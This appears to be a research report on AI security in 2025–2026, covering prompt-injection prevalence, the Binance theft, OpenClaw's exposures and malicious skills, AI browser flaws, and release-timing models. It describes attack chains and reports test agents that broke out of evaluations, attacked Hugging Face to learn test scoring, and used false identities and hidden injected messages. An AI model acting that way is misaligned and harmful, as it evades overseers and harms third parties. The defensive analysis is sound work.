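The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33. Google still expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work.

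In a third scan, the security company Forcepoint confirmed ten cases aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint noticed the same wording on unrelated websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

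### What security products detect

Security companies can see the text that reaches AI systems, including material that web scans don't cover. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the company's own detectors. Between March and May 2026, the detection rate for long malicious inputs rose about fivefold, to nearly 1% of everything the detectors observed, while the rate for short ones barely changed. Check Point sees this as evidence that indirect injection is growing, since hidden instructions usually arrive inside long material such as web pages and documents.

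That is a reasonable inference, but the detectors measured the text's length, not its source. Agents also take in far more outside material than chatbots do, so some of the rise may come from customers adopting agents rather than attackers trying harder. False alarms also matter when the rate is this low, because a detector that wrongly flags one in 200 harmless inputs would produce a detection rate of 0.5%, half the May figure, even with no attacks.

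Check Point's 1% is more than a thousand times the share of web pages with planted instructions, but the two figures don't conflict because they measure different things. The web scan counted every page, including millions that no assistant will ever open, and people reviewed the matches. Check Point counted inputs to its customers' systems and relied on its software to classify them. Neither figure measures the chance that a given assistant will be attacked this year. Estimating that would require counting attacks across a representative sample of assistants.

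Other counts are even harder to interpret. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, recorded about 91,000 sessions probing language-model services in one quarter, but one person with a script can produce thousands of them. Microsoft found 50 cases in which companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link stored an instruction in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The 31 companies responsible were legitimate businesses trying to influence recommendations.

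Criminals have also shown interest in indirect prompt injection. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) for 25 May mentions phishing campaigns that use it. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. The development of these tools is evidence of intent, and possibly of a market, but it doesn't show how many people the attacks have harmed.

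### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The previous record was a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit. Binance described a campaign that had begun in June, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that attackers reached the devices of the engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency. The attackers used a fake recruitment process, a tampered software download for developers, and Binance's internal AI tools.

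Two of these methods have nothing to do with AI. A job interview gives a stranger a plausible reason to talk to an engineer at length and perhaps to send files. A tampered download puts the attacker's code on a machine because the machine's owner chose to install it. The intruders used the AI tools to get closer to the people who controlled the money. Internal tools are useful for this because employees trust them and have already connected them to their work.

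Press accounts differed on how much the AI tools mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, focused on the tools. Vibe coding means having an AI system write software from plain-language requests. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, led with the interview. The security executive Ori Segal took a middle position in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), arguing that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Segal's view fits Binance's account best. The attackers used hijacked tools, but they also patiently deceived employees, and a group willing to spend months on the attack might well have found another route.

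Researchers had linked the theft to North Korea by 30 October. Binance had not confirmed who was responsible at that point, according to IBTimes UK's *'User Funds Are Safe!'* (2026). The FBI later blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

Binance said that it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, and that $2.85 billion, about 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reported that the company also rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers. The case is firm evidence that a state-backed group will use a company's AI tools when it can reach them, but a single case doesn't show how often that happens.

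### Stolen keys and poisoned packages

Attacks on the software around AI models are better documented. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to different AI providers and holds the access keys for each. Check Point Research reports that an attack on a LiteLLM gateway exposed all the login credentials the gateway was handling for customers. Another campaign, Bissa Scanner, collected login details for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally left open to the internet. Credentials for AI accounts were the most common type it stole. Thieves resell such access, and the buyer's activity is then recorded under the victim's name and charged to the victim.

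Malicious code can also spread through the packages that programmers share. In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of widely used packages and tens of thousands of code repositories, and stole developers' passwords and keys. Its code became public in May 2026. A copycat campaign, Megalodon, then hit more than 5,500 repositories in one afternoon. Its malware installed itself inside Claude Code and other AI programming tools and stayed there after a restart.

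Check Point's researchers had warned of a similar attack after finding that a settings file in a shared project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project. Anthropic fixed that flaw, but several other programming agents also load project files automatically and trust their contents. The real attack came months after the demonstration, so demonstrations can help predict which methods attackers will use, although they don't show how often attacks will happen.

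These counts come from confirmed incidents, but the units are repositories, files and credentials. One company may own hundreds of repositories, and a stolen key does no harm if its owner cancels it in time, so the total financial loss is unknown.

### How AI changes the attacker's side

People also use AI to attack ordinary computer systems. Those incidents should not be counted as attacks on AI systems, but they affect how many attackers an operator should expect and how persistent those attackers will be.

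The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment during the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

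Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model run hacking tools by itself. Security professionals built them to test their clients' defences. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Attackers pair the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

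The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and the agents run tools that a typical attacker could already get. But each attempt now takes less effort, because an agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns at once from its failures and never needs a break. An agent can now find a forgotten key within minutes, when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. In the formula for repeated attempts, p stays the same while k becomes very easy to increase.

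*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders access they could use later. The current attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agency is well placed to notice a trend because organisations across many sectors report incidents to it, but it published no figures, so the size of the rise is unclear.

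Check Point reports that a single attacker used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies, running more than 5,000 automated commands. The attacker put a jailbreak into a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, so it did not have to be repeated. The attack targeted both the AI system's safeguards and the agencies, and it harmed people who had never used the system. Criminal forums now sell ready-made files of this kind.

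The Gentlemen, an extortion group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, chose commercial models by asking which had the weakest safeguards. Its members talked about running a model on their own machines but admitted they didn't know how. Check Point concluded that criminals still aspired to self-host models more than they actually did it. The NCSC's remark about open-weight models suggests that this was changing by the autumn, though attackers can also rent access to an open-weight model.

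### When the attacker is an AI system

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

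Google, Anthropic and Meta lost control of tests, as OpenAI did. Over the summer, their models reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed another case in August. According to LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026), one of the institute's agents tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent worked out that an AI assistant helped run the project, and wrote a message that the assistant could read but people could not see. No human attacker had suggested this technique, which is called indirect prompt injection.

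These cases are few, and all of them began in tests where the agents were working on security problems, so they don't show that agents doing office work attack other systems. But they do make it harder to say who is behind an attack, because nobody at OpenAI or the institute intended these attacks, and an investigator would find no criminal motive.

### Why the counts mislead

Security companies count the attacks that their own products detect. Their customers are organisations that chose to pay for protection, and their detectors mainly find the kinds of attack the companies know about. The companies also sell more when the threat looks serious, so they have a reason to report a striking measure, such as a fivefold rise in one category rather than no change in another. Check Point published both figures, which makes its report more useful than most.

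Victims have the opposite incentive, because a company that admits a breach risks losing customers. Many victims also never find out that AI played a part. In most of the AI-assisted intrusions that Check Point Research studied, the attacker's own carelessness or the AI provider's monitoring revealed the use of AI, not the victim's defences. An attacker who runs a model privately and makes no such mistakes will probably not appear in the statistics. Prompt injection is just as easy to miss, as in the example of the email assistant.

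News coverage probably leads people to overestimate how often criminals hijack browser assistants and underestimate how often they steal passwords to AI accounts. A researcher who demonstrates an attack names the product, explains the attack clearly and is eager to discuss it, while thefts of access keys are repetitive and the victims prefer to keep quiet.

Vendors' figures probably overstate the number of serious attempts, since they include false alarms and pranks, while incident reports almost certainly understate the number of successful attacks. These biases affect different counts, so they do not cancel out. An operator deciding what to protect first can rely more on the confirmed cases, in which attackers mostly went after keys, developers' machines and trusted software. Few data thefts through prompt injection have been confirmed, but this is weaker evidence that they are rare, because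 a successful theft may leave no trace for the victim to report.

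## Does releasing early invite attacks?

Outsiders can attack an AI system only once they can reach it, so every release makes attacks possible, but an early release doesn't necessarily bring more of them than a late one. Ordinary software often went months before anyone published a serious flaw in it, and the AI assistant OpenClaw had been public for two months when criminals began to target its users. Popularity, broad permissions and weak default settings explain more of the attacks on OpenClaw users than the release date. The date matters mostly because it limits what the developer can repair beforehand.

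### Why sellers ship first

Long before AI, software companies had good reasons to release unfinished products. Anderson set them out in *Why Information Security is Hard* in 2001. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The first copy may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing. Customers who have invested in a program and its extras are reluctant to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a few months' lead can be worth more than a sound product. Anderson called the habit of shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3 "perfectly rational behaviour" in such markets.

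Security can also discourage the outside programmers a seller needs to write for a new platform, because strict access controls make their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why Windows 95 had so little security and why programmers could so easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. Developers of AI agents have the same incentive to limit security, because much of an agent's appeal comes from the number of services and add-ons it can use.

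Patching makes early release even more attractive. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled a firm that can repair its product after selling it. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, so the firm gains by releasing a buggier product early and repairing it once the market has grown. When two firms compete, the one that offers customers more value enters earlier than a monopolist would, with a buggier product, but also spends more on patches.

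The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* also reaches the less expected conclusion that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers go without a useful product while they wait, so an early release isn't necessarily reckless. But the model covers defects in general, and its conclusion is less reassuring when criminals search for the defects or when the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

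A developer that hosts its own model can patch it for everybody at once, which strengthens the incentive to launch early. But *Patching the Cloud* points out that a seller of hosted software bears more of the cost of defects than a seller whose customers run the software themselves.

Longer testing is the obvious alternative, but Anderson's arithmetic suggests that it achieves less than one would hope. Suppose a product contains 1 million bugs, and a tester needs on average 1 billion hours to come across any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours. The argument survives the slip.)

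Anderson notes that developers can avoid this problem if one repair removes a whole class of bugs, or if the security-critical part of the product is small enough to check completely. A developer who delays a launch would therefore probably gain more from making defaults safer and permissions narrower than from hunting bugs one by one.

### The quiet period after release

If software is weakest on the day it ships, people should find its flaws fastest in the first weeks. Ordinary bugs follow that pattern. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues checked whether exploitable flaws do too. They collected the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, and matched them against more than 30,000 vulnerabilities published between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from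 release to the first published vulnerability with the time from the first to the second.

The first wait was the longer one in 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. For major releases, the ratio was 1.8. The researchers called this a honeymoon and found it in both open-source and closed-source products.

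If people came across flaws at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in 50% of cases. If they found the easy flaws first, it would be longer in fewer than 50%. The 62% is therefore a moderate effect, but in the opposite direction from what is usually expected.

Clark and colleagues think the main reason is familiarity, since attackers need time to learn how a product works. In 77% of cases the first vulnerability also affected earlier versions. It had gone unnoticed in reused code, sometimes for years, so it was probably not easy to find. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high. Windows shows the same effect. In Windows Vista's first year, people found 66 vulnerabilities in it and 119 in Windows XP, which was then six years old. In XP's own first year, they had found only 28.

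The study counts only published flaws, so it misses any that criminals keep secret. New products also have few users, so growing popularity could produce much the same pattern as growing familiarity. Some versions shipped with flaws that were already public. When Clark and colleagues included those, the median wait fell to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, which means the honeymoon disappeared.

This is still good evidence against the simple claim that early release draws immediate attack. It also gives developers reason to doubt that a few quiet months prove a product is secure.

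AI agents probably get a shorter honeymoon because attackers already know a lot about them. A new agent usually runs on a familiar kind of language model and is open to prompt injection from the start. Attackers can try existing injections on the day it is released, much as they could with the versions that shipped with public flaws.

AI-assisted bug finding should shorten the honeymoon further. If attackers needed months because they had to learn an unfamiliar program, a tool that reads the whole program for them removes much of the delay. An automated system helped find the worst early flaw in OpenClaw, and by September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates. Finding out how much of the 110 days is left would require repeating the measurement on recent software. But a developer can run the same tools before launch, or let selected defenders do so, to leave attackers fewer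 flaws that are easy to find.

### OpenClaw becomes famous

OpenClaw is a free assistant that runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It connects to a language model the user chooses and can read email, browse the web and run commands. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. In the last week of January 2026 it became famous and changed its name twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot on the 27th and to OpenClaw on the 30th.

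Steinberger reported 2 million visitors in one week. Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, quotes Steinberger's warning that "most non-techies should not install this" in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. The installer also displayed warnings, but Cruz thinks most users clicked through them.

On 1 February the security company depthfirst published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Its automated code-review system had flagged one weakness, and a researcher there combined it with another. The resulting attack needed a single visit to a malicious web page.

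1. The page opens OpenClaw's control panel in the background, using a link that names the attacker's server as the place to connect to.
2. OpenClaw saves the new address without asking, connects to it at once and sends the secret token that proves who the user is.
3. The attacker now has the token, but most people run OpenClaw on a computer that outsiders can't reach. The malicious page gets round this because it is running in the user's own browser, which can reach it. OpenClaw did not check which website a connection came from.
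4. Using the token, the page changes OpenClaw's settings so that it no longer asks for approval before dangerous commands and runs them outside its isolated environment.
5. The attacker can then run any command on the user's computer.

As with the fake clicks in Claude for Chrome, the attack did not need to deceive the language model. Somebody else had found and reported the same bug, and the developers quickly fixed it by making OpenClaw ask the user to confirm a new address. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* lists the fixed version as 2026.1.29, which came out shortly before the details did. In MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation on 3 February as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a working demonstration existed but the agency had not recorded active attacks.

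More flaws soon followed. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify AI agents and uses OpenClaw as its case study, reports over 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw's sudden success, with nine new entries in four days in March. This record fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion that the first flaw found in a product may signal weakness and draw other people to it.

### Criminals go to the add-on market

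Criminals targeted OpenClaw users through malicious "skills", which was easier than exploiting the one-click flaw. Skills are add-ons that let the assistant do new tasks, and users can install them from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Secure Blink, a security company, dates the first wave of at least 14 malicious skills to 27–29 January. Fortune (2026) reported that they posed as cryptocurrency trading tools.

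Koi (2026), another security company, then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February the count had reached 824 out of more than 10,700 skills, though the malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation that told the user to install a helper program first. On a Mac, the helper was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500–1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive so that antivirus programs could not scan it. A few skills were subtler. Two contained working code for searching a betting market, with a line hidden in the middle that gave the attacker control of the machine.

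Koi counted uploads, so the number of victims is unknown. Intruder, which also sells security services, says it confirmed several cases in which attackers obtained keys and email content by manipulating the assistant itself, but gives no total.

Steinberger responded in early February by letting users report suspicious skills. ClawHub later added two automatic scanners, which helped but did not stop the uploads. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. One included 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Two others, published on 17 May, reused the false-prerequisite trick from January, and the marketplace's own check had passed one of them. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, made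 installation easier but still left the isolated environment off by default.

### How many installations were exposed?

OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer unless the user changes the settings. Many people changed them because they wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. Cruz describes two common ways they did this. Some users put another program in front of OpenClaw to pass on requests from the internet. OpenClaw treated those requests as local, so anyone might get in without logging in. Others switched off a check on which device was connecting. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but would accept the single letter "a".

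Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy installation who saw attackers' first probes within minutes. The more skilled attackers ignored the language model and sent commands straight to the program around it. Other decoys drew less activity. One described by the SANS Internet Storm Center logged 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products between 10 March and 13 April.

On 25 January a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels, according to a MITRE review (2026). Within weeks, published counts ranged from under 20,000 to 135,000. The original scans are Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), Cruz's work at Bitsight, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) adds a later search of Censys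 data. In the table, a port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections. OpenClaw normally uses port 18789.

| Scan | Date | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels under the two older names |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | about 17,500 | Control panels under all three names, on any port |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Every installation seen on at least one day, usual port only |
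| SecurityScorecard | February, first 24 hours | 40,214 | Installations, at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | February, later reading | over 135,000 | Installations, from the same continuing scan |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that answered on four ports, nearly all on the usual one |

Part of the spread in these counts comes from real growth. Censys saw the count rise from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. SecurityScorecard noted that exposure normally falls after a first scan as people install patches, but here it kept rising as more people adopted the software.

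The methods differ as well. Censys searched only for the older names, but it can't have missed many installations, because Hunt.io found just 8.8% of its own under the new name. Hunt.io also found that only 47% used the usual port, so Cruz's scan of that port may have missed about half of those online. But Cruz added up 13 days of scans, so the total includes installations that people tried for an afternoon and then removed. SecurityScorecard's first count was 40,214 installations or 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

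The highest number, from The Register's report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, is the hardest to explain. Adoption was fast, and SecurityScorecard's total roughly tripled. But the number of exposed installations linked to previous breaches rose almost a hundredfold, from 549 in SecurityScorecard's early results to about 53,300 in a later figure given by Strobes, a security company. This suggests that growth was not the only cause and that SecurityScorecard had probably changed at least part of its method.

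CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March. That figure compares SecurityScorecard's highest count with one from Censys, a different scanner. Censys' counts rose from 21,639 to 63,070 over the same period, although its search terms also changed. *ASTELD* later cited more than 500,000 exposed installations, of which over 15,000 were open to takeover. The 15,000 figure is close to one from February, so it and the 500,000 figure probably come from different dates.

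Exposed installations can still be protected, and most of those that Censys saw required a token. The share vulnerable to attack is therefore a better measure of danger than any of the totals. Penligent, a security company, cites SecurityScorecard's finding that 15,200 of 42,900 addresses, or about 35%, appeared vulnerable to remote takeover.

Many of the vulnerable users were running old versions. Strobes reports that 78% of exposed control panels still had one of the older names, which suggests that their owners had not installed the repaired version. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations increase after OpenClaw had replaced it, and could not find out why. Some of those older versions could run without a password.

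### Three AI browsers

AI browsers allow a rough comparison between open and limited launches, because three developers released similar products within four months in 2025 to audiences of very different sizes.

Perplexity opened its Comet browser on 9 July to its highest-paying subscribers and some people on a waiting list, and made it free to everyone on 2 October. Brave, a rival browser maker, privately reported a serious flaw on 25 July. Its researchers had hidden instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the browser looked up the user's email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. Brave published the flaw on 20 August and then found that it was still not fully fixed.

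OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas to all Mac users on 21 October, but only paying customers could use the agent that acts on web pages. Within a week, researchers had made Atlas follow instructions hidden in documents and shown that it could treat a malformed web address, pasted into the address bar, as a command from the user. In December OpenAI installed a model that it had trained against injections found by its own automated attacker, and acknowledged that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

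Anthropic was more cautious with Claude for Chrome, which it gave to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August. The company published the first serious weakness itself. In its tests of 123 cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safety measures and 11.2% with them. In one test, an email disguised as a security notice got the assistant to delete the user's messages. Anthropic opened the preview to all its top-tier subscribers in November and all paying customers in December. ClaudeBleed and the fake-click flaw became known in 2026, when far more people could use the product.

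Researchers demonstrated all these attacks, and their disclosures did not report any criminal use. None of the three products went long after release before someone showed how to attack it. This was almost inevitable for Atlas, because anyone who had read about the attacks on Comet in August knew what to try when Atlas was released in October.

The limited preview reduced exposure while the known weakness was at its worst, though the product still had flaws. A thousand users over three months make about 90,000 user-days, a total that a million users would reach in just over two hours. The comparison can't show whether a limited launch attracts fewer attacks, because the three products also differed in their models, defences and popularity.

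### Separating the date from everything else

OpenClaw's popularity, rather than its release alone, seems to have attracted attackers. If release alone were enough, criminals should have gone after its users in November or December, but the malicious uploads began on 27 January, the day web searches for "clawdbot" peaked. Cruz measured a 177% jump in exposed installations between that day and the next.

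Attackers also had good reason to expect valuable data. People had connected their assistants to mailboxes, work accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, which made the assistants much better targets than equally popular programs without such access. About a third of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit posed as cryptocurrency tools.

Weak defaults then made the attacks easy. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a study of reported OpenClaw security problems, sorted the weaknesses by type. Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3%, exposure 18.4% and injection 16.7%. The first two categories, more than half of the total, concerned who could reach the assistant or its data and what it was allowed to do, and a developer can improve both before launch. Unsafe execution, which includes malicious skills, made up only 11.7%, although it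 was the criminals' main route. The shares are based on reports and don't measure how much harm each weakness caused.

The causes can't be fully separated in a single case where they all occurred in the same week, but it helps to imagine changing them one at a time. If Steinberger had released the same software six months later, criminals would probably have arrived six months later, with better AI tools. If he had released it on the same date but ClawHub had reviewed skills before publishing them, the campaign behind 335 of the uploads would have been much harder to carry out.

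By the definition of premature release used so far, the one-click flaw counts against OpenClaw only if its developers knew of it when they released the affected versions. The option to run without a password is harder to excuse, because the danger was plain and the developers could fix it by removing the option, as they did when they renamed the software at the end of January. In their defence, this was a hobby project that its creator gave away with clear warnings, and nobody planned for it to become famous in a week.

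Rapid growth was a separate problem. Koi argues that a marketplace needs security checks before it becomes large, because people can no longer review everything by hand once there are 2,000 skills. A company that hosts its product can slow growth with a waiting list, but Steinberger could not, because anyone could copy the code.

### The case for learning through deployment

Developers have a serious argument against waiting. They say a laboratory can't reproduce everything people will do with a system, so some weaknesses appear only in use. They argue that it is better to find these gradually, while the system is still fairly weak and has few users. OpenAI has argued this for years, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its browser preview.

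The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse while outside partners studied how convincing the text was and whether extremists could adapt the model. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

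It is hard to tell how much the staged release contributed. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be much use to criminals. Two recent graduates had also published their own copy of the full model in August, so the last stage of the delay did little to stop anyone determined to get it. The nine-month delay did give researchers time to build and test detectors for machine-written text before the strongest version came out.

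OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the successor it hosted itself, supports the argument better. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that the misuse it had detected included spam for dubious medical products. More testing for disinformation would not have revealed this kind of misuse.

Browser tests of Claude Opus 5 suggest that browser agents have also improved since their launches. Some of the improvement may come from what Anthropic learned from its early users, but the company also ran its own test attacks throughout, and its published results don't separate the two effects.

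OpenClaw's developers also learned a great deal from deployment, including about flaws covered in more than 100 security advisories. But they couldn't limit the number of users while they learned, or install the repairs on other people's computers. Learning through deployment works better when the developer can see how people are misusing the system, repair every copy and hold back the next group of users until the repair has worked. If something goes wrong, a developer that hosts its agent can return to an earlier stage, while one that publishes its model's weights can only decline to publish the next version.

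## When should a model useful to both sides be released?

Learning through deployment is a good reason to release a system early if its misuse does little damage, but a weaker one for a dual-use model, which is useful for both attack and defence. A model that can find flaws in software can find them for anyone, and most of the harm falls on people who run that software and may never have heard of the model. Two mathematical studies from July 2026 examine defender-first access, in which the developer gives selected defenders the model before releasing it to the public. Both find that a head start can help, but only if defenders use it to repair flaws before attackers catch up. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best-documented trial so far, defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them.

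### The 90-day rule

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this question. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, keep it secret, or tell the vendor privately and publish later. Suppose the vendor needs 60 days to write a patch but would rather work on new features. Publishing at once gives attackers 60 days to exploit the flaw before a patch exists. If the researcher never publishes, the vendor may put off the patch for years, and anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it in the meantime. Telling the vendor privately that the flaw will be published in 90 days gives it a reason to write the patch and enough time to finish.

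Arora, Telang and Xu analysed when to disclose a software vulnerability in a 2008 paper. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), they found that the best delay is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make the vendor hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

According to Landolt and colleagues, this arrangement works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know the flaw. The vendor must patch it before attackers find it on their own. And users must be able to install the patch in less time than attackers need to turn it into an attack. The third condition matters because a patch shows where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, a technique called diffing, and then attack everyone who has not updated.

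AI weakens all three conditions. Many people with similar models can easily find the same flaw, and the time from patch to working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. The benefits of disclosure were uncertain even before AI. In 2005, Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and publishing flaws makes software much better. If anyone with the newest model can find the flaws, when each side gets the model matters more than when someone publishes a particular flaw.

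### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues treat the release date as a move in a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

1. The developer commits to a window, the number of weeks in which only the defender has the new model. The attacker has to make do with the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides.
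2. Each week the defender and the attacker each try one action on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit (a working method of attack), or wait for the patch and use diffing.
3. Each action succeeds with a probability that depends on which model the player has. A player who fails can try again the next week. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds.
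4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week until the game ends after 48 weeks. Each use does 1 unit of damage at first, and less as users install the patch. About 11% of users install it each week, so everyone has it after nine weeks.
5. The researchers work backwards from the last week to find the best play for both sides under each possible window. They then subtract a cost for every week of delay and choose the window with the best result.

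An action that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of success at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. If both sides have the model, the attacker needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

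to reach a working exploit, and the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

to ship a patch. The defender's individual steps are at least as likely to succeed as the attacker's, but there are more of them. Now suppose the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with weekly chances of 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for building an exploit. The attacker then needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks, and the defender usually ships first.

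| Release policy | Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to exploit | Weeks to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld from both | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders first | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving everyone the better model speeds up both sides but roughly doubles the attacker's average lead, from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving defenders the model first puts them ahead by an average of 1.5 weeks. That margin is thin enough that a lucky attacker will often win anyway, and half the users still lack the patch more than four weeks after it ships.

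### Where the 24 weeks come from

In the full game with two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Under public release, the defender's expected result is −13.22, roughly the damage from 13 weeks of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. The window improves this by 3.48, or about a quarter, and makes attacks about a fifth less frequent. The assumed penalty for delay, 0.05 a week, reduces that gain by 1.2.

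Giving both sides a better model helps the defender much less. Landolt and colleagues gave the attacker and defender the same model. When they upgraded it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's result improved only from −13.79 to −13.22, while the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

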